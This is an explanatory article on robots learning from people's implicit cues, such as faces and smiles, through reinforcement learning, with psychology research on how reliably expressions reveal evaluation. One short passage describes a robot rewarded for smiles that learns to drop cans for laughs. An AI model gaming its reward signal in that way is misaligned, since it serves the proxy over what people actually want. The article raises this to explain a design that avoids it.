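# Implicit social cues as feedback when people teach robots

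## Social cues, explicit feedback and reward

People who watch a robot work smile, wince, look away or mutter, mostly without meaning to tell it anything. Researchers in human-robot interaction have tried to use these reactions as a teaching signal. The idea grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to improve its score. A programmer usually writes the scoring rule in advance, but here only the person knows the rule, and the robot has to infer it from their reactions.

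*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a person sits across a table from a robot arm that is supposed to put only aluminium cans into a recycling bin. Participants had a stake in the robot's performance because they earned $2 for each correct item and lost $1 for each wrong one. When the arm picked up the wrong item and dropped it in the bin, a camera facing the person could record a frown as the gripper closed, then a pout, a shake of the head, an eye roll, or a glance from the bin to the arm and back. A microphone could record a sigh or a sarcastic "oh, great".

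An implicit cue is a facial expression, glance, tone of voice or gesture that carries information about how a person judges the robot, without the person meaning it as an instruction. Explicit feedback is a signal the person gives on purpose to teach, such as pressing a button, saying "no" or pushing the robot's arm away from the bin. Because the difference is intention, the same facial expression can be either. A person might frown without meaning to, or frown deliberately because an experimenter has explained that the robot reads faces. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) asked some of their participants to make a happy face for good behaviour and a sad one for bad, and described this to them as explicit feedback.

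The line between explicit and implicit feedback is blurry. *Invisible Strings* (2026), a paper on what robot designers can learn from puppetry, treats explicit and implicit communication as two ends of a spectrum. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a roboticist at Yale, says she isn't sure which category language belongs in, and points out that "good job robot" can be praise or sarcasm depending on the tone.

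Researchers don't use the word "implicit" consistently either. Some apply it to silence, reasoning that a trainer who withholds criticism has implied something. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to brain signals, which a computer decodes into reward for a simulated robot arm. Brain signals are not social cues, though, because other people can't see them.

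### Reward, policy and learning from buttons

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions, rewards and policies. A state is the situation at one moment. For the sorting robot, this is where the arm is, what the gripper holds and which objects remain on the table. An action is what the robot does next. After each action, the robot receives a numerical reward, which in the sorting task is +2 for a can in the bin, −1 for any other object in the bin, and 0 the rest of the time. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. A policy assigns a probability to every action available to the robot in every state.

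The robot tries to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, this means maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, replaced the written reward function with feedback from a person. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), needs only a person to watch an agent and press one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent treats each press as a label on what it has just done. It uses these labels to fit a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the feedback the person would give for action a in state s, and then takes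 the action with the highest predicted feedback.

Every press corrects the model. If the model predicted +0.2 for an action and the trainer's press counts as −1, the error is −1.2. The agent shifts the model's weights by a small fraction of that error, so the same action gets a lower prediction next time. After enough disapproval, the action's prediction falls below another's and the agent switches. This is why Knox and Stone found they could often do without random exploration. The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions as the trainer would.

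The original TAMER agent looks no further ahead than the next press. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because the trainer has already looked ahead. In one of their two test tasks, a simulated car has to roll back and forth between two hills to gain momentum, and a trainer who understands this can immediately approve of rolling backwards. When no press comes, the agent does not update its model, because the trainer may be distracted or may have finished.

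Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The earlier methods in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five or fewer by then, but one reached more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games. Agents trained with human feedback therefore learned faster but had a lower peak performance. In a test of *Deep TAMER* (2017), a neural-network successor, nine trainers each spent 15 minutes teaching an agent to play a bowling video game, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's own average score.

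Giving feedback with buttons, however, requires the trainer to keep watching, judging and pressing. Candon argues in *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback* that this interrupts the interaction and adds to the person's mental load. She had seen this in her own lab. She told AIhub that people playing a Space Invaders game alongside a small humanoid robot could rate its help but mostly didn't, because they were busy playing.

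People give less feedback over time even when training is their only task. When Li and colleagues had museum visitors train a Mario-playing agent, feedback dropped steeply after the early stage. Fatigue isn't always the reason. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent wouldn't improve any further. In either case, the agent stops receiving feedback.

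Reacting takes no extra effort from the person, because the reaction would have happened anyway. This is Cui and colleagues' main argument for using reactions, though they expect a minute of reactions to carry less information than a minute of explicit feedback and to be harder to interpret. Candon began her doctorate hoping to have robots learn from implicit cues alone, but found it too hard. The model in her dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, learns from both implicit cues and explicit feedback.

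### A reward function nobody can see

Cui and colleagues call their problem learning from implicit human feedback. They keep the states, actions and discount factor of ordinary reinforcement learning, but the reward function R^H belongs to a human H, and the robot never receives its output. Instead, the robot receives observations x, such as a second or two of video of the person's face. These observations arrive asynchronously and don't correspond one to one with the robot's actions.

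The observation function, Ξ, ties the two together. Take any stretch of states and actions, and any reward function the person might have. Ξ gives the probability of each possible reaction:

Ξ: P(x | states and actions so far, R^H)

In the sorting task, Ξ would contain the probability that this person frowns, given that the arm has just put something other than a can in the bin and that she wants only cans there. The robot tries to get as much reward as possible under R^H, which it can only guess at. This model resembles a partially observable decision process, a standard model for robots that can't see the whole state of the world, and here the hidden part is what the person wants.

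Counting a smile as +1 and a frown as −1 is unreliable because a reaction depends on more than reward. In Cui and colleagues' model, reactions also depend on what the person currently believes about the task and expects of the robot, so they can change while the reward R^H stays fixed. For example, someone might groan when the robot puts the first wrong object in the bin, but just sit there at the tenth because they have given up on the robot. The tenth mistake has the same reward as the first, but a robot that treated facial expressions as reward would score it as an improvement.

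Sometimes a person's reaction has nothing to do with the robot. Candon told AIhub about a clip from an online version of her Space Invaders study in which a player suddenly looks confused and upset. Someone who saw only her face would rate the robot poorly, but the game record shows that an alien had just hit her ship and she had lost her first life.

A robot rewarded for smiles will maximise smiles, so if dropping cans gets a laugh, it has an incentive to drop more. Treating the reaction as evidence removes that incentive, at least in principle, because the robot uses the laugh to update its estimate of what the person wants and then acts on that estimate. In Cui and colleagues' method, the robot holds a belief, which can be a probability for each reward function the person might have, and revises it as reactions come in. The decoder is the part that turns recorded cues into an estimate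 of reward or error; Cui and colleagues call theirs a reaction mapping.

### Action units and face-tracking software

Most of the pixel values in a video are irrelevant to what the person thinks, so Cui and colleagues' decoder starts from a description of the face in action units. These are coded movements of particular facial muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, as in a frown, and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, as in a smile. The codes describe only movement, so a lowered brow is coded as action unit 4 whether the person is annoyed, concentrating or squinting at the sun.

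*OpenFace 2.0*, by Baltrušaitis, Zadeh and colleagues, describes the free software that Cui and colleagues used to code facial movements. It runs in real time on video from an ordinary webcam, at about thirty frames a second. For each frame, it outputs whether each of 18 action units is present and, for 17 of them, how strong it is. It also gives the position and rotation of the head, the direction of gaze of each eye, and the coordinates of 68 landmark points on the face.

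Some of those numbers are much better than others. Baltrušaitis and colleagues compared the software's intensity estimates with the labels in a standard set of face videos, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Action unit | Movement | Correlation with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Lip corners pulled up | 0.85 |
| 4 | Brow lowered | 0.70 |
| 1 | Inner brow raised | 0.64 |
| 2 | Outer brow raised | 0.50 |
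| 15 | Lip corners pulled down | 0.39 |
| 20 | Lips stretched | 0.22 |

The software measures smiles well but downturned mouths badly, which makes disapproval harder to detect. Its gaze estimates are also rough, with an average error of about 9 degrees, or 16 centimetres at a distance of one metre. That may be accurate enough to tell a look at the bin from a look at the arm, but not to distinguish between two adjacent cans. Cui and colleagues used the action units and head pose but not gaze.

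Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025) present the current version in *OpenFace 3.0*. It makes all of the measurements with one shared network, which they report is faster and more accurate than the old toolkit, and it adds a label for one of eight emotions. The label is convenient, but an emotion isn't a judgment of the robot. The player who lost her ship, for example, would presumably have been given a negative label.

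### How much one frown is worth

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose, in an invented example, that a person frowns after 30% of a robot's bad actions and 10% of its good ones. A frown is then three times as likely after a bad action as after a good one, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the person frowns after the robot's latest action, how likely is it that the action was bad?

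How strongly a frown indicates a bad action depends on how often the robot behaves badly. Suppose a robot takes 100 actions, half of them bad, and the teacher frowns after 15 of the bad ones and 5 of the good ones. Of the 20 frowns, 15 follow bad actions, so a frown raises the probability that the action was bad from 50% to 75%.

If a more competent robot gets only 10 actions in 100 wrong, the bad actions draw 3 frowns and the 90 good ones draw 9. Only 3 of the 12 frowns follow a bad action, so a frown raises the belief that the action was bad from 10% to 25%. Although the person and the frown are the same as before, the robot's action was probably right.

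In symbols, the rule is:

P(bad | frown) = P(frown | bad) × P(bad) / P(frown)

The calculation is easier with odds, because the odds of a mistake after a frown equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 3, odds of 1:1 become 3:1, which is 75%, and odds of 1:9 become 3:9, which is 25%. A fixed rule that scores every frown as −1 ignores the starting odds. It does the most damage to a robot that is already good at its job, because most of the frowns that robot receives are false alarms.

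The absence of a frown is weak evidence that an action was good. A calm face follows 70% of the bad actions and 90% of the good ones, a ratio of about 0.78, which lowers a 50% belief that the action was bad to 44%. Frowns are stronger evidence. Three of them at the same kind of action would raise the competent robot's belief from 10% to 75%, provided each frown is independent of the others. Often they aren't independent. For example, someone with a headache frowns at everything, so three frowns from her are only slightly more informative than one.

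Cui and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to whole reward functions. Suppose the sorting robot doesn't know whether the person wants only cans in the bin or wants the table cleared. It bins something other than a can, and she frowns. If she wants only cans, the action was bad and a frown had a 30% chance; if she wants the table cleared, the action was good and a frown had a 10% chance. The frown therefore triples the odds that she wants only cans. The two percentages form a very small observation function. In the driving game that Cui and colleagues used for training, the possibilities are the six ways of matching three kinds of object to three reward values, and the learner starts by giving all six equal probability.

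This inference depends on the 30% and 10% frown rates, which the robot has to learn or be given. If people frowned equally often after good and bad actions, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the robot could learn nothing from frowns about whether an action was good, however many it saw.

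## What a facial expression reveals about a person's evaluation

The frown rates in the example above, 30% after bad actions and 10% after good ones, were invented, but psychologists have measured similar quantities. They have measured how often people make a particular face when they feel a particular emotion and, in fewer studies, how often they make it when they don't. They still disagree about what these rates mean and what purpose facial expressions serve.

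### Three accounts of facial expression

Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard, the best-known proponents of basic emotion theory, held that humans evolved a small set of emotions, each with its own characteristic facial expression. *From seeing to showing*, a paper on how people produce expressions, gives Ekman's list as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, with more complex emotions as combinations of these. In one version of the theory, an angry face has furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. Real faces vary around this prototype. If an angry person smiles, a basic emotion theorist would usually say that she is suppressing a scowl or following a social rule about when to show one.

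Some evolutionary researchers have since dropped the claim that every emotion has its own facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion can evolve without one, because showing an emotion to others has disadvantages as well as benefits. Its examples of emotions that seem to lack a distinctive expression include envy, jealousy and regret. Disappointment with a robot could easily lack one too.

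Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view focuses on how a facial expression affects the person who sees it. In *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (2018), Carlos Crivelli and Fridlund treat a smile as an invitation to play or be friendly, and a scowl as pressure on the other person to give way. A person need not be happy to smile or angry to scowl. Crivelli's fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea fits this view. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues report that islanders interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that basic emotion theory assigns to fear as a threat to attack.

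Lisa Feldman Barrett, that review's first author, holds a constructionist view. She holds that "anger" refers to a varied category of episodes, each built by the brain from past experience, the state of the body and the situation. Someone angry at an obstacle might scowl, but might also laugh or stare if that suits the situation better. A basic emotion theorist would attribute this variation to interference with the normal expression, whereas Barrett considers it part of the expression.

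Suppose someone scowls as a robot arm drops a jar. Ekman would take the scowl as a sign of anger, and Fridlund would take it as a push for the robot to do something else. Barrett would want to know what the person was doing and how that person usually behaves. Fridlund's reading is the closest to feedback because it connects the scowl to what the robot does next, but that reading applies only if people treat a robot as an audience.

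### How often the expected face appears

Barrett and colleagues wanted to test the everyday belief that you can tell what someone feels by looking at their face, and they set four criteria for it. They say that their review is not meant as a verdict on Ekman's theory.

Reliability is how often people make a facial expression when they feel the emotion, such as how often they scowl when angry. Specificity is high if people rarely scowl when they aren't angry. Generalisability requires both results to hold across studies and populations, including infants, people born blind and people in small, remote societies. Validity requires independent evidence that the person was angry. For reliability and specificity, Barrett and colleagues count 70% to 90% as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

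Reliability was weak. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the predicted face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the face and the measure of emotion was 0.31. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and otherwise do something else, such as cry or smile.

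Specificity was mostly unknown, because most studies didn't report how often people made the face without feeling the emotion. This is a more serious gap for a decoder than low reliability. The likelihood ratio of a scowl, as evidence of anger, is:

P(scowl | angry) / P(scowl | not angry)

The numerator of the fraction is the reliability, and the denominator is one minus the specificity. If the reliability is Barrett's 25% and people scowl in 2.5% of the moments when they aren't angry, the ratio is 10, and a scowl raises the estimated probability of anger from 10% to 53%. If they also scowl in 25% of the moments when they aren't angry, a scowl is no evidence of anger. Low reliability mainly makes the evidence rare. Someone who scowls in a quarter of her angry episodes has about a two-in-three chance of scowling at least once in four such episodes, if they are independent.

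Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), who also carried out the 76-study analysis, reported three new meta-analyses in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* The average co-occurrence between an emotion and its complete predicted expression, coded in action units, was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when partial expressions were included. The average correlation between how intensely people reported feeling an emotion and the intensity of the predicted face was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

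*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on this work, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It argues that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the pooled results from earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology.

The two sides mostly use different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is large for a psychology experiment, but it means that the intensity of the emotion accounts for about 9% of the variation in facial expression (0.30 squared), far too little to judge one person's emotion from one photograph. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review that calls for more research on spontaneous expressions, describes a similar middle position: researchers generally agree that the link is above chance, but it is weak and variable.

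The comment also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left studies of changes within the same person out of their main analyses. This matters for robots because a robot can compare a teacher's face now with the same teacher's face a minute ago. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis* made this kind of comparison. Within players, felt and expressed emotion correlated at 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. Players may overestimate how much they show, but the link also held when coders judged their reactions. After won points, each extra unit of reported intensity multiplied the odds of a visible reaction by 1.95 when coders judged and by 2.11 when players did.

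*Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* reports a less encouraging result from people watching films chosen to surprise, amuse, disgust or sadden them. Reported emotion predicted only three of the twenty action units that the researchers could observe (the raised inner brow, the tightened eyelid and the raised upper lip), and it did not predict smiling. Only 29 people rated each kind of film, so the experiment could have missed weaker links. The difference may also arise because tennis players care who wins the point, while film viewers have nothing at stake. If so, the $2 that Cui and colleagues paid for each correct item probably made their participants' faces easier to read than those of people with nothing at stake.

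### Smiles without happiness

Face-tracking software measures smiles better than most other expressions, but people smile for many reasons. Psychologists long took the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that people can make it on purpose, and that it often accompanies submission or friendliness instead. Happy people often don't make it. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 fighters made one in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighters said they were.

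Frustration can make people smile too. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (2012), Hoque, McDuff and Picard first asked people to act out frustration, and about 90% of them did not smile. They then actually frustrated people with a long web form that lost their answers when they submitted it. About 90% smiled, even though they reported being frustrated. A program that treated those smiles as reward would have learned to repeat the behavior that frustrated people.

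Hoque and colleagues then tried to tell these frustrated smiles apart from smiles of delight at a pleasant video. Human viewers did worse than chance on the frustrated smiles. A classifier that used how each smile developed over time got 92% right overall. This suggests that the problem is partly measurement, since a single frame doesn't capture the timing that separated the two kinds of smile. But the classifier only had to choose between two situations the experimenters had set up, whereas a person watching a robot might also smile from politeness, embarrassment or amusement at its mistakes.

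### Similar faces in similar situations

The best evidence that facial expressions follow similar patterns worldwide links them to situations rather than feelings. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to look for associations between expressions and contexts such as weddings and sporting competitions. The data came from about 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries, according to Technology Networks' *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Commonly Shared Around the World*. Each kind of expression had its own pattern of associations with contexts, and 70% of this patterning was preserved across 12 world regions. Keltner says in a University of California release by Anwar that this supports Darwin's view that emotional expression is universal.

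The 70% describes how closely the pattern in one region resembles the pattern in another, not how often a face identifies its context. Cowen and colleagues also couldn't ask the people in millions of clips how they felt. Someone at a wedding may smile because she is happy or because guests are supposed to smile, and both would produce the same link between weddings and smiling. The result therefore doesn't settle the argument between Ekman's followers and Barrett.

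A link from situations to faces may be more useful to a robot than a link from feelings to faces. Cui and colleagues' observation function maps events and the person's wishes to a reaction, with no emotion in between. But weddings and football matches are broad categories, and a robot has to distinguish between two events that happen seconds apart in the same room.

### Onlookers' labels and people's own reports

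Researchers need correct answers to train or test a system that reads faces. They usually ask onlookers to label the face, or ask the person what she felt. Barrett and colleagues point out that neither method is objective, and that no objective measure of emotion exists. Even skin conductance, a measure of sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. They recommend calling a match with onlookers' labels "agreement" instead of "accuracy".

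How much onlookers agree depends on how the researcher asks. Barrett and colleagues rate the evidence from adults in industrialised countries as follows:

| Task | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| React spontaneously, in a laboratory or elsewhere | Weak | Unknown |
| Pose the face for a named emotion | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Pick an emotion word for a face from a short list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
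| Describe a face in their own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |

Asking people to pick an emotion from a short list hides disagreement about what a facial expression means. Someone who has to choose between happiness, fear, surprise, anger, sadness and disgust will probably call a scowl anger. When researchers instead provided stories about other states, participants matched the same scowl to being determined or puzzled.

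The situation also matters. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers judged the same photographs differently depending on whether they also saw the scenario.

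Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text, can now take the onlooker's role. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares such models with four expert raters on fine-grained emotions, and finds that whether agreement is below or above expert level depends on how the model is asked. One standard prompt requires exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detects only three has to make up the other 22. One model given this prompt agreed with the experts no better than random ratings did. The experts also disagree with one another enough that the main scores cover only the five categories, out of 40, on which they agree most. Even perfect agreement with the experts would show only that a model can predict how a person looks to experts.

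Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), of Monash University and the Australian research agency CSIRO, used both kinds of answer in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*. The title refers to how software trained on acted faces often mistakes concentration for anger. In their first study, 60 onlookers watched clips from a set of 36 in which a robot passed materials to someone building a bird feeder. The onlookers described the person's emotions in a sentence or two, and Google's Gemini 2.5 did the same. Another program converted each description into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

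The faster version of Gemini scored 0.860 against the onlookers. The comparison system, a face classifier combined with an object detector, scored 0.771 even with answers as basic as "neutral person, scissors, chair", so the scale effectively starts well above zero. When Hong and colleagues made Gemini answer in the same format, its score fell to 0.810, and its remaining lead came mostly from naming objects. On the emotion word alone, the two systems scored 0.808 and 0.799, a difference that was not statistically significant.

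In the second study, 40 people filled bags with sweets that a different robot delivered. By design, the robot stopped too far away on some deliveries. The participants described their own feelings after each delivery, and Gemini's descriptions now scored 0.693, which Hong and colleagues call moderate alignment. They think the score most likely dropped because the model has access only to what an onlooker could see, not to what the person feels.

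That explanation is plausible, but the two studies aren't closely comparable. They used different tasks and videos, and the participants wrote their reports afterwards, when they may have rationalised their first reactions. Hong and colleagues also don't report onlookers' descriptions of the second set of videos, so it's hard to tell how well a human could have done and how much of the drop comes from feelings that weren't visible. The score of 0.693 doesn't show that the model failed to detect what people felt, because there is no figure for how an uninformative answer would have scored in the second study.

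### From a face to a reward

Claims that a robot can read approval from faces often merge three separate inferences. The first is from face to emotion (she is scowling, so she is angry). The second is from emotion to evaluation (she is angry, so she thinks the robot is doing badly). The third is from evaluation to reward (she thinks the robot is doing badly, so its latest action deserves a low reward).

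Each of these can be false when the others are true. One of Hong and colleagues' onlookers described a woman in a poor handover as slightly anxious about the task she was performing. If the onlooker was right, her anxiety was real, but it was about the bird feeder, not the robot. The Space Invaders player was similarly upset about losing her ship. Someone can also laugh at a robot and still think it is doing a terrible job.

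Turning a person's evaluation into a reward is difficult even if the robot reads that evaluation perfectly. She may be judging the last five minutes of the robot's behavior, or wincing at a collision that she expects but that never happens. She may also be comparing the robot with what she expected of it, so that by its tenth mistake she no longer groans.

A reward decoder has to make this last inference, because reinforcement learning requires a score for something the robot did. It also has to infer the person's evaluation from their face, but it doesn't have to infer an emotion first, and doing so can lose information.

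In another invented case, a person gets angry after 40% of a robot's bad actions and 5% of its good ones. She scowls in 25% of her angry moments and 5% of the others, so a scowl is five times as likely when she is angry. But she scowls after 13% of bad actions and 6% of good ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2 for bad actions. A scowl is weaker evidence of a bad action than of anger because anger is itself an imperfect sign of a bad action.

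Now suppose that the robot's mistakes also puzzle her, so that she scowls after 20% of the bad actions that don't make her angry. The scowl is now a worse sign of anger, but it follows 22% of bad actions and still only 6% of good ones, so the ratio rises to about 3.7. A test of emotion recognition would count the puzzled scowls as errors, but a reward decoder can use them because confusion about what the robot is doing also suggests that something has gone wrong.

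Appraisal theories of emotion give a psychological reason to expect this more direct route. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* that, according to these theories, a person appraises an event and particular appraisals directly produce particular parts of the expression. Observers first infer the appraisals and then decide on an emotion. An appraisal, such as the judgment that an event gets in the way of a goal, is already close to the evaluation the robot needs.

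One-year-olds are more likely to approach an unfamiliar object when a caregiver reacts to it positively, and to stay close to the caregiver when the reaction is negative. Barrett and colleagues conclude that infants can tell pleasant reactions from unpleasant ones, at least in people they know, but see no clear evidence that infants recognise specific emotions. This suggests that a learner can use a face as guidance without first naming the emotion, though it doesn't prove that a robot can.

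The most serious objection to skipping emotions is that pleasant and unpleasant expressions don't correspond to good and bad robot behaviour either. The frustrated people in Hoque and colleagues' experiment smiled, and people building bird feeders frown with concentration whether or not the robot performs well. If someone concentrates hardest when the robot hands her a difficult part at exactly the right moment, her frown might even be evidence that the robot behaved well. A decoder given only the face can't distinguish these cases. It also needs data on what the robot did, what the person was doing and, ideally, how that person usually reacts. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that emotion researchers combine many measurements, including weak ones, and analyse people individually.

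Robot researchers have an advantage over emotion researchers, who have no independent measure of anger and must rely on someone's judgment that a person was angry. Cui and colleagues paid people $2 for each can in the bin, so they knew which actions were good for the person watching. They could check a decoder against those payments without asking onlookers or participants to name a feeling. Ordinary use has no such payments, so what a decoder learns from paid participants has to carry over to people whose preferences nobody set in advance.

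## Spontaneous reactions and expressions performed for the robot

People's facial expressions also depend on who is there to see them. Spontaneous expressions arise unprompted, and people make performed expressions on purpose for the robot to read, but a lot of everyday behaviour falls in between. For example, someone who smiles at a disappointing present hasn't planned the smile, but she probably wouldn't have smiled if she had opened the present alone.

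Ekman explained such smiles with display rules, the conventions by which people tone down, exaggerate or mask their emotional expressions in public. On his account, an emotion first produces its own facial expression, which people then alter to follow the convention, so the faces they make in private should show their emotions most accurately. If he is right, a robot would get the best evidence from a teacher who feels unobserved.

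### Bowlers and absent friends

Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, observed people at a bowling alley, where a bowler sees the result of her throw while facing the pins and then turns round to face everyone else. Over 1,793 balls, bowlers often smiled while looking at and talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second sample of 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins but often smiled at their friends. All About Psychology's *The Psychology of Smiling* gives the rates of smiling after a strike or spare as 4% while facing the pins and 42% after turning round.

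The two moments differ in more than the audience, though, because a smile takes time to form and the bowler doesn't face the pins for long. Outcomes also had more effect at a hockey game, where Kraut and Johnston found that fans (3,726 faces) smiled both when they were socially involved and after events that favoured their team. Of 663 pedestrians, those who were talking were much more likely to smile, while good weather made only a slight difference. Overall, social interaction predicted smiling more reliably than good events did.

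Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, avoided the timing problem by showing everyone the same video and changing only the company they had. Sixty-four students watched 13 minutes of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. Sixteen came to the laboratory alone and watched alone. The other 48 each brought a friend, who either sat in the next chair, supposedly watched the same video in another room, or supposedly went off to fill in psychological tests. Electrodes on the students' cheeks measured activity in the muscle that pulls up the corners of the lips. To keep the students from thinking about their faces, Fridlund told them the electrodes picked up brain waves.

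| Company | Left cheek activity (log scale) | Right cheek activity (log scale) | Reported happiness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friend | 1.20 | 1.33 | 58 |
| Friend believed to be taking tests | 1.28 | 1.32 | 61 |
| Friend believed to be watching elsewhere | 1.44 | 1.43 | 54 |
| Friend in the next chair | 1.45 | 1.44 | 65 |

Students smiled more with company, but the differences in their happiness were not statistically significant. When converted back from a logarithmic scale, muscle activity on the left side was nearly twice as high with a friend in the next chair as with no friend, and activity on the right was about a third higher. Students who sat alone but believed a friend was watching the same video elsewhere smiled about as much as those with a friend beside them.

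Fridlund also described the set-up to 24 undergraduates and five graduate students who specialised in faces and emotion, and asked them to guess the results. Both groups expected smiles to follow happiness and underestimated how much an absent friend would affect smiling. An engineer who scores each smile as +1 also assumes that smiles follow happiness.

The experiment had only 16 people in each condition and used a single happiness rating for the whole video. People whose friend was taking tests didn't smile significantly more than people with no friend, so the effect of a friend who isn't sharing the experience is uncertain. Fridlund also doesn't rule out a role for emotion. But *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery* (1990), by Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues, reported a similar social effect. People who imagined enjoying themselves smiled more when the imagined scene was more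 social.

Defenders of display rules could argue that the students were following a public habit in private. Fridlund thinks this argument undermines the theory's main evidence, because the experiment usually cited for display rules treated the expressions of people watching alone as pure emotion. *An Audience Effect on Smile Production in 10-Month-Old Infants* also presents a problem for the theory. It reports that an audience affects smiling in babies, who can't have learned many conventions, and that emotion doesn't appear to explain the effect.

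Fridlund also doubts that people alone in a psychology laboratory ever feel sure that nobody is watching them. Someone teaching a robot with a camera pointed at her face has even less reason to feel unobserved.

### Whether a robot counts as an audience

Fridlund's list of imaginary company includes animals and objects that people treat as partners, such as dolls, houseplants and "errant golf balls". A robot easily fits that description, but it's harder to show that people smile at a robot the way they smile at a friend.

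In *Human Smile Distinguishes between Collaborative and Solitary Tasks in Human-Robot Interaction*, Kirstein, Fischer and colleagues (2015) analysed videos of 30 people who had a two-armed robot fetch them the six parts of a wooden toolbox. The participants had to work out how to instruct the robot, which a hidden engineer operated in response to their gestures. Each person smiled 5.1 times on average while instructing the robot, 4.3 times while taking parts from it and 1.4 times while assembling the box. The paper's totals of 236 smiles at the robot and 42 during assembly don't quite match these averages, but both sets of figures show much more smiling at the robot than during assembly.

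Kirstein and colleagues take this as evidence that people treat the robot as a social actor. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the robot stood across the table the whole time and a second engineer stood behind the participants for safety, so there was always a human audience. People might also smile less during assembly because using a drill takes concentration.

The occasions on which people smiled are a bigger problem for using smiles as reward. Of the 30 people, 19 smiled when the robot didn't react, 17 when it was slow, and 8 when it made a mistake such as dropping a piece. Eleven smiled when it first responded to their movements, the only occasion listed that was clearly positive. Kirstein and colleagues suggest using smiles to tell whether a person is interacting with the robot or working alone. Their data support this use much better than they support treating smiles as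 approval.

Fischer, Jung and colleagues argue in *Emotion Expression in HRI* that people often display an emotion because the situation calls for it, whatever they feel, which may explain smiles like these. They cite a storytelling experiment in which listeners made about as many facial gestures as storytellers, and of similar kinds. Yet storytellers' physical arousal peaked as they approached the climax, while listeners' peaked when they couldn't tell whether the story called for a positive or a negative response. Similarly, a person might smile when a robot hands her something because people smile when they are handed things.

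Children's reactions to robots differ in ways that fit display rules but don't prove that such rules are at work. In *Who is more expressive during child-robot interaction*, Shahid, Krahmer and colleagues had Pakistani and Dutch children play a card-guessing game with the iCat robot. Judges found the Pakistani children much more expressive than the Dutch ones, and younger children more expressive than older ones. *Child-robot interaction during collaborative game play* used a similar game and found that 8-year-olds were more expressive than 12-year-olds. Among the 12-year-olds, losers were more expressive than winners.

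Other people in the room also matter. *How the presence of others shapes the user experience of service robots* asked people to imagine using a robot in front of an acquaintance or a stranger, and the observer affected how expressive they wanted the interaction to be. However, the study measured only preferences and did not record facial expressions.

None of these experiments varied only the robot's role as an audience, as Fridlund did with friends. A direct test would show everyone the same robot behaviour but lead only half of them to believe that the robot could see their faces. A large study with a video game instead of a robot comes fairly close.

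### Training Mario in a museum

Li and colleagues ran their study at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. The agent used TAMER, and visitors pressed its usual keys to signal approval or disapproval. They took part in groups of up to four, usually family or friends. Group members sat at separate tables in the same room, facing away from each other, with a camera on each screen.

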